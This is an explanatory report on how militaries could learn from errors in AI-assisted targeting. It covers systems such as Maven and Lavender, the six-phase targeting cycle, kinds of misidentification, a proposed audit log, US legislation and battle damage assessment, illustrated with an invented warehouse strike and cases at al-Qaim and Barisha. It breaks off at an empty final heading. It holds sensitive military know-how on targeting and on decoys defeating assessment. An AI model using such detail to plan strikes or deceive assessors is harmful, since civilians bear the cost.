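# Learning from Mistakes and Verifying Outcomes in AI-Assisted Military Targeting

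## What AI-assisted targeting is and what learning from its results requires

AI-assisted targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to find, rank and recommend people or objects for a military to attack. It uses AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions to people, who decide whether to strike. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone switches it on. Both decision-support systems and the people who use them make mistakes. Whether either improves depends on someone finding out after a strike that a recommendation was wrong, and on that knowledge affecting the next one.

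Decision-support tools predate the current wave of AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates them to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees. They are also common in civilian life. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of navigation software, which proposes a route while a person drives. Many older tools follow fixed rules, so one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same range for the same inputs. A machine-learning tool builds its own rules from examples. It marks an object as a missile because the object resembles things labelled "missile" in its training data. This lets it handle problems too messy for hand-written rules, but when it goes wrong there may be no single faulty rule to find and fix.

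### One building, from sensor to strike

In this invented example, a two-storey tyre warehouse stands on the edge of a town in a country at war. A satellite photographs the town each morning, a drone films the road, and an antenna logs the mobile phones nearby. A detection model searches the images and draws a box around three vehicles in the warehouse yard, labelled "military truck" with a score of 0.86. Software then joins the detection to whatever else the army holds about the same spot, a step called data fusion. Here it adds a target database entry that lists the warehouse as a store for rocket parts, and a phone that was once near a launch site. A ranking tool puts the warehouse eleventh among the day's two hundred candidates. An analyst opens the entry, looks at the pictures and passes it on. A legal adviser and a commander agree to the strike, and an aircraft drops one bomb.

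The score of 0.86 concerns only trucks. The commander most needed to know what the building was for, and nothing in the chain measured that. That information came from the database entry, whose age may not have been obvious to anyone looking at the screen.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false identification by a decision-support system does damage only if a human accepts it and acts on it. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own deliberation. The ICRC report adds that a system that merges several analyses into one output can reduce the human's role to approving or rejecting that output. A bad strike therefore has at least two possible sources of fault, the recommendation and the approval, and fixing one may not fix the other.

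### The systems in use

The US programme Maven began as Project Maven, which used computer vision to find objects in imagery. Its current platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines such detections with other data for commanders.

According to unnamed intelligence officers whose account Fortune (2024) relayed, the Israeli system Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many traits of a militant they matched, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. The facts are disputed, and *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the press account as an illustration without vouching for it.

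Press accounts associate another Israeli system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), with buildings and other sites rather than people. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) presents both tools as support for intelligence analysis. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that reliable details are scarce.

The US military now uses these tools routinely. About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All US combatant commands use it (Defense One, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike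 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

Neither number is a count of AI recommendations. The Pentagon is extending Maven to logistics and budgeting as well as targeting, and "helping" could mean anything from nominating a target to displaying it on a map. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes adoption among NATO's European members as uneven. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* names Ukraine, Gaza and Iran as places where advanced militaries use such AI.

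### The targeting cycle

US forces use these tools within an established procedure, the targeting cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides into six phases. In the first, the commander sets objectives and guidance. In the second, target development, staff build an electronic folder on each candidate target, check the candidate against the commander's guidance and the law of war (validation), and place it on a target list. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools. The third phase involves matching weapons to the target and estimating the harm to its surroundings. In the fourth, the commander decides and assigns forces, and in the fifth, units plan and carry out the attack. The sixth, combat assessment, covers what the strike did, including damage to the target and its surroundings, and whether a second attack is necessary.

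The phases can overlap, and the whole cycle can take less time. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025), which keeps the six-phase structure, sets a time horizon of days or weeks for planned targets and hours for targets of opportunity.

Vetting, an optional check in the second phase, is an assessment by intelligence agencies of the intelligence behind a target. It is for candidates that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of possible dual use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every candidate, because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. The rule is sensible if somebody can tell which cases are risky, but the warehouse might not have looked risky because it already had a tidy entry on file.

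Blanchard and Bruun find reported uses of AI in nominating and ranking targets and in tracking them during a mission. They list damage assessment as a possible use, and they consider the use of AI to set a commander's objectives more an aspiration than a fact. An army that used the same detection model to choose a target and to assess the damage would be checking the model against itself.

### Verification before the strike and after it

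The main legal check comes before the attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military and not civilian. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which would bind them anyway.

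Wolf extends the duty to the whole process. People can reduce the risk of attacking a civilian by mistake when they decide which classes of people or objects count as lawful targets, when they choose the features the software will look for, when the software sorts individual cases, and in the last minutes before the attack. In the warehouse case, one of the decisive checks may have been due months earlier, when a developer chose to treat trucks in a yard as a sign of military use. The ICRC holds that the legal judgement stays with humans throughout, and that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the law.

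Compliance with Article 57 depends on what people could feasibly check at the time, while verification after the strike tries to establish what was true. A commander can do everything feasible and still hit a tyre dealer, or skip the checks and turn out to be right. A count of legal violations is therefore a poor measure of how often targets are wrong, and there may still be something to learn from a strike when everyone involved is cleared.

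Knowledge from past strikes changes what a commander can reasonably assume before the next one. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that the lawfulness of an attack depends partly on whether the commander knew, or should have known, of the risk. The "should have known" standard matters because an army could otherwise protect itself by never examining the results of its strikes.

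### Four kinds of error

**Misidentification** means striking a person or object wrongly believed to be a lawful target. Suppose the warehouse held tyres and the trucks belonged to a haulage firm. From the air, the strike would still look like a success, because the bomb landed where it should and the roof is gone. The evidence of the mistake is on the ground, in the rubble and the identities of the dead. The army will learn of it only if someone visits the site or people there can get the army to listen.

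**Harm to bystanders** is easier to spot. In this case, the warehouse did hold rocket parts, but the blast also killed people in the café next door. Pictures show damage outside the target, and the army can compare the outcome with its estimate from the third phase. Because the identification was correct, retraining the detection model on this case would fix nothing. The fault more likely lies in the choice of weapon, the timing or the estimate.

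The third case is **a stale or wrong record**. The warehouse stored rocket parts until four years ago, when the unit moved out and a tyre dealer moved in. This overlaps with misidentification, since the old record leads to the wrong target. It deserves its own name because the date on a stale entry can reveal the problem before anyone drops a bomb. Woodcock and Dorsey relay testimony from a former US target analyst that facility records went years without review, although developed targets were due for revalidation every three to five years. They cite this testimony in connection with the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A record that was never right, for example because of a mistyped coordinate, is harder to catch, since its date may be recent.

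The last error is **a missed real target**. The rocket parts are in a barn two kilometres away that the detection model did not flag. Without a strike, there is no crater and no combat assessment. The army may learn of the barn when rockets are fired from it, or from captured papers, or never. Missed targets therefore make improvement hard to measure. Raising the score at which the software nominates a building will probably put fewer tyre warehouses on the list, but also fewer barns full of rockets. An army that studied only its strikes would notice that it was hitting fewer warehouses without noticing the barns it had missed.

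### The five steps of a learning loop

To learn from any of these errors, a military has to complete a feedback loop, a route by which the result of a strike changes later recommendations or decisions. It has five steps:

1. Record what the system recommended, from which data and with which version of the model, and what people did with the recommendation.
2. Observe what the strike actually hit.
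3. Judge whether the target was what the recommendation made it out to be and, if it was not, which part of the process failed.
4. Correct that part.
5. Re-check later cases to see whether the error has become rarer.

The fourth step involves a choice, because learning can take place in the model, the database or the organisation. Engineers can retrain the model, which may change its output for every yard with trucks in it, for better or worse. Somebody can correct the database entry, but this fixes only that entry, so the depot across the road, entered from the same old survey, keeps its old label. The organisation can change how people work, for instance by requiring a new photograph before any strike on a target whose entry is more than a year old.

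Any of the three can happen without the others, and a claim that "the AI has improved" may refer to none of them. Wood and colleagues object to the word "AI" for much this reason. One Palantir product they describe, MetaConstellation, combines image models, language models and user-set alert rules, and each would need a different repair. Harper reports Stanley's remark that military users take the process and rework it to improve things, which describes organisational learning. The remark doesn't specify what counts as an improvement. It could mean greater speed, which an army can measure without finding out what was in the warehouse.

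Go back to the tyre dealer, then, and let each step fail in turn.

If nobody saved the recommendation, an inquiry a year later may establish that the target was wrong but not why. The truck detection, the old entry or the stray phone could have caused the error. The engineers might retrain a detection model that had worked properly and leave the old entry uncorrected.

Suppose instead that the records are perfect but the only observation is a satellite picture of a collapsed roof. An analyst cannot tell from the picture whether tyres or rocket parts burned inside. The army files the strike as a success. If anyone later uses that file as training data, it will train the model to repeat the mistake, because it labels a tyre warehouse as a rocket store.

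Judgement can fail even when the facts are known. A local journalist publishes photographs of the tyres, and an officer confirms that civilians died. The officer's form has a section for casualties but none for whether the building was a valid target, so the officer records the case as harm to bystanders, and the army concludes that it should use a smaller bomb.

Failures of correction are harder to notice. An investigator may find that the warehouse's database entry was four years out of date, but record this in a legal file that the database staff can't access. The database then continues to list both the ruined warehouse and the depot across the road as rocket stores.

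Finally, the army may do all of this properly and introduce its rule about fresh photographs, but never check whether the rule works. If complaints about wrong targets fall over the next six months, the rule could be the reason. It could also be that analysts look at the new photograph for two seconds and approve the target as before, and that complaints fell because the front line moved and the journalist left town. To find out which, someone would have to take a sample of later strikes, including ones that nobody complained about, and establish what was in the buildings.

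## Recording which strikes relied on AI

To learn from its strikes how well a model works, an army has to know which strikes the model had a part in. Suppose it carries out 1,000 strikes, 400 on targets that software nominated and 600 on targets that people found alone. Investigators working carefully on the ground establish that 30 strikes hit the wrong thing. If 24 of those were on targets the software nominated, its error rate is 6%, against 1% for people. If only 6 were, the rates are 1.5% and 4%. The army should probably restrict the software in the first case and use it more in the second. If it knows only the totals, it can't tell which case it is in, however good its investigators are.

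Laboratory tests can't replace records of which strikes relied on AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites early testing in which Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and only 30% of the time in snow. Such figures help an army decide where to use a model, but they don't show whether an object misidentified as a tank ever reached a target list, or whether an analyst caught the error.

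### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three US service members in Jordan. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that it had struck more than 85 targets with more than 125 munitions.

Later that month its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg News that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets for those strikes (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). She said the algorithms helped to find potential targets but not to verify them, and that a person checked every step that involved AI. The sentence that ties Maven to the 85 strikes is Bloomberg's paraphrase, and it could mean either that a model nominated every target or that a model searched the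 region and helped staff to shorten a list.

One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi border town of al-Qaim. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), his brother Anmar says the strike hit a parked car a few metres from Abdul-Rahman and that the family needed two days to gather his remains. Most sources in Airwars' incident file called him a civilian, but one post listed him among a militia's dead. The file also includes the US claim that a secondary explosion caused some of the damage.

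The car may have been the wrong target, al-Rawi may have been a bystander near a correct target, or stored weapons may have killed him. A faulty recommendation could explain the first possibility but is a poor explanation for the other two.

In May 2024, CJTF-OIR (2024), the US-led task force against Islamic State, was still reviewing the case. On 31 December, it accepted in its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) that two civilians had "more likely than not" died in al-Qaim and the Syrian town of al-Mayadeen, but did not say who died where. A condolence letter to the family followed in January 2025. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) then listed one death, of an adult man in al-Qaim, and none in al-Mayadeen. The unit involved had neither visited the site nor interviewed witnesses, although airborne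 sensors had observed the strike clearly. Neither report's entry for the case mentions AI.

Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had been the source of the error, and published the answers in March 2026. A spokesperson first cited a comprehensive internal investigation and said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that the command also said the military had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the advance estimate of collateral damage.

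Airwars treats the two answers as an apparent contradiction. They are compatible if the strike's file has no place to note the use of AI. An investigator would then find no indication of it even if Maven had picked the target. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the reply implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike. That may go too far, because the record could be on a Maven server that the spokesperson couldn't or wouldn't search. Whether the record exists makes little difference to learning if the people who review the strike don't see it.

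### The car at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

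The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After the broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson described it in her book *Project Maven*. For more than six years, anyone outside the military who examined the case did not know that a detection model had been involved.

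On this account, the model correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If Barakat is also right, the mistake was treating the vehicle as hostile, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether a person or another piece of software made that judgement. Training the model to detect fewer vehicles would not correct that mistake.

At al-Qaim, the military admits the death but can't say whether AI was involved. At Barisha, a detailed report describes what the AI did, but the military denies the harm. Engineers can't learn much from either case until someone establishes both what the AI did and what harm the strike caused. Outsiders can't work from totals either, because the number of Maven-aided strikes remains classified, so Shabibi's analysis of Somalia is limited to what changed after Maven arrived.

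### What existing records leave out

Militaries log their strikes. Central Command could count targets and munitions within hours, and when a report of civilian harm comes in, staff search for US operations within a certain time and distance of it. The public entry for al-Qaim gives the date, the two towns, a case number, Airwars' reference numbers and map coordinates. The annual report adds the type of operation and the number of dead and injured. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) acknowledges 153 civilian deaths for 2025, compared with two for 2024, but it keeps the same columns, none of which shows how a target came to be on the target list.

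The target folder is a more natural place for that information, since it holds the intelligence behind a candidate. But staff build it to justify a target, so it may contain only what supported the final decision. The folder on the tyre warehouse could include the picture of three trucks but omit the version of the model that labelled them and the ten candidates that ranked higher. Staff may record less about targets that appear at short notice. An unnamed US official said that the aircraft on 2 February also hit some "dynamic targets" that emerged as the mission began.

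The nearest thing to a labelling rule comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and took over much of Project Maven. Airwars reports that in 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Whitworth, acknowledged that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. An analyst who opens such a product can see that AI made it, but the label is attached to the product and not to any strike. If the analyst copies a coordinate from the product into a target folder, the label may not be copied with it. Whitworth also said that the agency wanted to use AI "for everything", and if every product carries the label, it will no longer help anyone decide which ones to doubt.

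### A minimal audit log

An audit log is a lasting record that links a recommendation, its data and model version, the human decision and the strike. Seven fields would be enough to start with. The entries below are invented and continue the tyre warehouse example.

| Field | Entry for the warehouse | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strike identifier | The number used in the strike log and in any casualty report | Which recommendation lay behind this strike? |
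| Model version | Detection model 4.2, ranking tool 1.9 | Which version made the error, and does the current one repeat it? |
| Inputs and their dates | Image from that morning, database entry four years old, one phone location | Was the information out of date when the software used it? |
| Score | "Military truck", 0.86; rank 11 of 200 | How high was the score, and what did it measure? |
| Alternatives shown | "Haulage lorry", 0.11, hidden behind a menu | Did the analyst see an innocent explanation? |
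| Time spent on review | Analyst 40 seconds, legal adviser 3 minutes | Was there time to check anything? |
| Human changes | None | Did people correct the recommendation, or introduce the error themselves? |

Every strike needs a log entry, with "none" entered in the model field if no AI was used. Otherwise a blank could mean either that nobody used AI or that nobody recorded it, which is the ambiguity in Central Command's first reply. The log should also include recommendations that people rejected, so that the army can learn how often its analysts catch bad ones.

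A version number is of little use unless the army also keeps the model and the original inputs. With both, an engineer can run the old model on the old photograph, confirm that it returns "military truck" with a score of 0.86, and then try the repaired model on it. This works less well for chatbots, which may answer differently each time and which their vendors may retire, so the army has to save their output in the log.

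Review time is the least reliable field in the log, because a screen can be open without anyone looking at it, and analysts will learn to leave it open if commanders punish short reviews. Logged times would still be better than what outsiders have now. The best-known figure for Israel's Lavender system, about 20 seconds per target, comes from one anonymous intelligence source describing his or her own practice, while a log would show the full distribution of review times.

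### Rules proposed and adopted since 2025

The Pentagon already has a general duty to keep records. DoDI 3000.17, an instruction from December 2023, directs it to collect and archive accurate data on its operations "to the greatest extent practicable" and to document the causes of civilian harm. Taken literally, this would include logging the AI's contribution to a strike, because investigators can't rule out the AI as a cause of harm if its role was never recorded.

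Congress has since moved towards more specific rules. According to ARI, an advocacy group, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 directs the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse. This produces an inventory of software but doesn't record which strikes used it.

Two U.S. Senate bills from June 2026 come closer. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* explicitly covers target recommendation. Before deployment, the Pentagon would need logging and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* lists some of what the records would contain, including "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", to the maximum extent practicable.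 That could cover the inputs, the score and any changes humans made, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the model version, the review time or an identifier shared with casualty reports. Just Security also finds that the Senate proposals give little guidance on what information the military must retain.

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 includes similar ideas. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June. Section 1647 of that version would set up a repository of failures involving autonomous weapons and military AI. The House version includes its own incident-reporting programme and would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. The revised policy would have to address auditability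 and traceability. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension to planning and target selection a "big change".

An incident repository can miss strikes that a log would record, because somebody must recognise an incident and connect it with AI before filing it. Central Command found no errors in the al-Qaim strike and no indication that AI was involved, so its staff would have had no reason to file a report.

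The defence bill was not yet law on 8 December, when the House printed a new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators can drop or rewrite what the committees proposed. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, says that he lacks the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes and that he is "not looking for detail like that."

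### Secrecy, workload and blurred causes

A full log would be valuable to an enemy because it would show which sensors watched a place and which disguises had fooled the model. That is a reason to guard the log, and perhaps to store its parts separately, but engineers can still use secret records to repair a model. Kelly's bill would keep its incident repository under the normal classification rules and provide for closed briefings to Congress.

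Whether to tell the public is a harder question, although officials have already disclosed AI's role in large groups of strikes. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Confirming or denying AI's role in a single strike reveals somewhat more, because the enemy knows what was at the target. But a log kept entirely secret would not have helped Barakat, and it is hard to see what harm an answer would have done two years after al-Qaim.

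The workload objection is right about paper forms. US and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in 40 days of the war with Iran, or 425 a day, according to an Airwars count cited by Just Security. At that pace, a form that took ten minutes per target would take about 71 hours of staff time a day, or nearly nine eight-hour shifts. People in a hurry would fill it in badly. Software can save most of the seven fields automatically when someone clicks "approve". The strike identifier is probably the hardest to record, because the attack may come days later and get its number from a different system. The army has to write the software to link the two only once.

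A more serious problem is that the cause of a strike is often unclear. By the time a commander approves the strike on the warehouse, a detection model, a database, a ranking tool and perhaps a chatbot that summarised the file have all contributed, along with several people. Whether "AI" caused the strike has no clear answer, but the log can be useful without one. If the log stores each tool's output separately, engineers can rerun the ranking with one input left out. If the warehouse drops from 11th to 140th without the old database entry, that entry put it near the top. If it stays 11th whichever input they remove, several sources supported the high ranking, and the engineers then need to check whether those sources were independent.

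The analyst may have looked at the yard only because the software had drawn a box there. No log can show what the analyst would have noticed in an unmarked picture, and nobody can rerun the analyst's decision to find out. The published account of Barisha is unusual because it includes what the human observers had missed.

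## How damage from a strike is assessed

US forces determine what a strike did through combat assessment, the last phase of the targeting cycle. Even a complete log of the software's recommendations doesn't show this. For the assessment, they follow CJCSI 3162.02A, *Methodology for Combat Assessment*, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in July 2021. The instruction still seems to be in force. It is in the Joint Chiefs' list of directives, which also has entries from February 2025. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment Course Syllabus* (August 2026) covers "CJCSI 3162" but doesn't give a version letter.

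Combat assessment has four components: battle damage assessment, collateral damage assessment, munitions effectiveness assessment and the re-attack recommendation. Commanders use them mainly to determine whether the attack damaged the intended object and whether to attack it again.

### From one roof to a whole supply of rockets

Battle damage assessment has three phases, which start with a single object and widen in scope. Phase 1 covers physical damage. Intelligence staff close to the attack gather the aircrew's report, video from the aircraft or weapon, and any new pictures, and compare them with pictures taken before the attack. They then grade the damage. A building can be undamaged, lightly, moderately or severely damaged, or destroyed. Some attacks, such as jamming a radar, cause no physical damage, so the staff grade the change in the target instead.

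Each grade comes with a confidence level, which US damage reports give as "possible", "probable" or "confirmed". The levels let a commander tell a building that someone has clearly seen in ruins from one that disappeared behind smoke. The school teaches them with Enclosure H of the instruction, along with the physical signs that matter for each type of target, which it calls battle damage indicators. The confidence level applies only to the damage. If a report lists a "rocket store" as "destroyed, confirmed", that means somebody is sure the building has collapsed, not that anyone has confirmed it was a rocket store.

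In Phase 2, analysts assess functional damage by estimating how well the target can still function and how long repairs will take. This assessment can differ sharply from the physical damage grade. A power station that loses only its transformers, a small part of the site, may produce no usable electricity for months. Analysts therefore need to know which parts a target depends on, and the school has its students work with a Defense Intelligence Agency handbook on these "critical elements". Analysts also draw on intercepted communications, human sources and engineers, so a higher headquarters or an intelligence agency usually does the work.

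Phase 3 combines many such reports into an assessment of a target system, such as an air defence network or an electricity grid. The combatant command normally leads this assessment, with help from national agencies, and the result shows whether the campaign is getting closer to the commander's objective.

Collateral damage assessment, covered in Enclosure D, deals with people and objects other than the target. Staff examine the surroundings in the same pictures and can compare what they find with their estimate from before the attack. The instruction also requires them to pass on signs of civilian casualties, and a separate review then decides whether a report of harm is credible. This is probably where combat assessment is most likely to expose a misidentification, because dead civilians inside a supposed rocket store are a reason to ask what the building was, but it depends on someone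 noticing the signs.

In a munitions effectiveness assessment, operations staff and weapons specialists work out whether the bomb hit its aim point and whether the fuse worked. They may recommend a different weapon, fuse setting or angle of attack. The re-attack recommendation combines all of this into advice to the commander on whether to strike again, strike differently or leave the target alone.

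### Full marks for the wrong building

The invented entries below show what a careful assessment of the strike on the tyre warehouse might record. The division of labour is typical but varies between commands.

| Part of the assessment | Who does it | What they work from | Entry for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Intelligence staff near the attacking unit | Bomb video, aircrew report, drone picture | Destroyed, confirmed |
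| Functional damage | Analysts at a higher headquarters | The same pictures, the target folder, intercepts | Can no longer store rocket parts; a year to rebuild |
| Target system | Combatant command and intelligence agencies | Reports on every known rocket store | One of nine stores out of action |
| Collateral damage | Intelligence and targeting staff | Pictures of neighbouring buildings | None seen |
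| Munitions effectiveness | Operations staff and weapons specialists | Release data, video, the crater | Two metres from the aim point; fuse worked |
| Re-attack | Operations and intelligence staff together | Everything above | Not needed |

Nobody was careless, and most of the entries are true. The building can no longer store rocket parts, as recorded, but it never stored them. The analysts took its function from the target folder, where the error originated. The "one of nine stores" entry is false for the same reason. Two employees may be under the roof, where cameras can't capture them.

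A damage report may contain no information about whether the target was correctly identified. Suppose an army strikes 100 buildings, ten of them wrongly identified, and its bombs destroy nine buildings in ten regardless of what is inside. Staff will record 90 successes, nine of them on wrong targets, and ten failures, one of them on a wrong target. The error rate is 10% in both groups, so reading all 100 reports would not help anyone work out which targets were wrong.

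Observing what happens after a strike would help identify what was hit. Stored rocket fuel often explodes after the bomb does, and tyres burn for hours with thick black smoke. Suppose 90 of 100 strikes hit real rocket stores, and that 60% of real stores produce a second explosion but only 5% of other buildings do. Then 36 of the real stores and nine or ten of the wrong targets would burn without one. The error rate would be about 21% among strikes without a second explosion and roughly 1% among those with one. This difference is far from proof in any single case, but an army with few investigators could use it to decide where to send them first. A second explosion is also easy to misread, since a car's fuel tank can explode too.

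Phase 3 offers another chance to catch mistakes. If analysts have judged eight of nine rocket stores destroyed and the enemy fires as many rockets as before, some of what they believe is wrong. The strikes may have hit the wrong buildings. But analysts could equally conclude that the enemy had more stores than anyone thought, which leads to more targets rather than a review of the old ones.

Students at the Joint Targeting School practise assessing damage to a bunker, a building, a power station, a fuel depot, a bridge or airfield, and radars, and then to a whole target system. For each single target, they brief the physical and functional damage and, if the scenario calls for it, the weapon's performance and the collateral damage. None of the published objectives is to check whether the target was correctly identified in its folder. The omission is understandable in a five-day course on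 damage, since identification is part of target development, and the syllabus lists the separate instruction on target development as a reference. But target development takes place before the strike, so nobody can yet check the target's identity by examining the rubble.

### The feedback loop for weapons

The US military has a working way to learn from results for one part of a strike, the choice of weapons, which is known as weaponeering. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) produces the software that planners use for this task. According to *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* (2022), by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), the tools estimate the type and number of weapons needed for a given effect while limiting the risk to civilians.

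Before a strike, the software might give one bomb with a delayed fuse an 85% chance of destroying a steel-framed warehouse. After the strike, the log and the video go to the JTCG/ME, whose analysts compare the prediction with what happened. If steel-framed warehouses stay standing more often than the model predicts, the analysts can correct the model so that later planners get a better estimate, then test the correction against later strikes.

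According to DOT&E's 2023 report on the programme, automated collection brought in more than 90,000 "strike products" for analysis in fiscal 2023. A product is probably a file, such as a video or a log, rather than a strike. DOT&E's 2025 report states that the group's tools and data supported more than 500 strike packages that year. The most visible operations of the period used about 3,600 weapons. Those operations were the Poseidon Archer and Rough Rider campaigns in Yemen and Midnight Hammer, the June 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites.

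The JTCG/ME can improve its models using data from a strike on the wrong building, because a tyre warehouse shows how a steel frame responds to a blast as well as a rocket store would. The group doesn't need to know who owned the building, so improvements in its models are not evidence that targets were chosen correctly. It also supplies methods for estimating collateral damage. Analysts can use strike video to correct the predicted reach of a blast, but the predicted number of deaths also depends on how many people were in the building and the street, which someone has to count.

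There is no publicly known equivalent for target identification. One may exist in secret, although it would be odd for the Pentagon to publish accounts of the weapons programme every year and never mention a counterpart. In principle, the same design would work. Before a strike, the software or the analyst would state how likely a building was to be a rocket store. Somebody would later establish what it was, and a permanent office would compare the estimates with the findings across all commands. If targets rated 90% likely were correct only 70% of the time, the office would know how far to lower the ratings.

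The middle step takes the most work. Video the aircraft already records can show where a bomb landed, but learning what was in the building may require a visit, a witness or captured documents. The repository of AI failures proposed in the Senate's defence bill would supply only some of this information, because it would leave out strikes that went to plan, which the JTCG/ME can also use. Ten failures could come from 20 strikes or from 20,000, so an office that received only the failures couldn't judge how reliable a model was.

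### What assessors could not see, from Kuwait to Iran

Even physical damage is often hard to establish. Before the ground offensive of the 1991 Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led US Central Command, wanted air attacks to reduce Iraq's armour by at least 50%. Masterson, in *Using Assessment to Achieve Predictive Battlespace Awareness*, writes that the agencies tracking progress disagreed widely. Commanders asked for more assessments than the available sensors could support, and there were too few trained analysts. A tank dug into sand may look intact from above even though its crew is dead, and two pilots can each claim the same wreck. The US Army's headquarters in the region eventually counted only a fraction of the kills that pilots reported, and the fraction varied by type of aircraft.

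The agencies couldn't agree on how many Iraqi tanks were left, even though the problem was comparatively easy because everyone agreed that an Iraqi tank in the desert was a lawful target.

Sensors for assessing strikes remain scarce because they are also needed to find new targets. The US struck about 340 targets a day in the 2026 Iran war. Keeping a drone over each one for half an hour after the strike would have taken 170 flying hours a day, or about seven drones in the air around the clock, without counting travel between targets. Faster targeting makes the shortage worse. Israeli officers have described dropping post-strike checks for some targets in Gaza.

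Assessors also lose information by waiting. Smoke and cloud can hide a site until the next satellite pass or the one after. By then neighbours have carried out the dead, families have often buried them, and a bulldozer may have cleared the road. A drone that arrives a day late may record a collapsed building and an empty street, and an analyst may take the empty street as a sign that nobody died.

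Video from above can show that a person fell, but it rarely shows whether that person was a student or a fighter. The US military had a clear view at al-Qaim and still took almost 11 months to accept that civilians had probably died in the attacks that night.

The difference between physical and functional damage is clearest with underground targets. In Operation Midnight Hammer, US bombers dropped 14 very large penetrating bombs on two Iranian enrichment sites. Satellite pictures of Fordow, which lies under a mountain, showed the entry holes but not the halls below. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the CIA both had access to this evidence. Within days, a leaked preliminary DIA assessment, made with low confidence, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at months, while the director of the CIA said that rebuilding the main facilities would take years.

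Decoys can also make strikes look more successful than they were. After the 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO credited its aircraft with successful strikes on 93 tanks, although its own team on the ground found far fewer wrecks. Serbian forces had towed some vehicles away and set out dummies. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A strike on a decoy is the result of a misidentification, though it may harm no civilians, and an assessor who is also fooled will record it as a hit on a real launcher. An army could therefore have an excellent strike record even if its detection model can't distinguish decoys from real weapons.

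### Software that compares before and after

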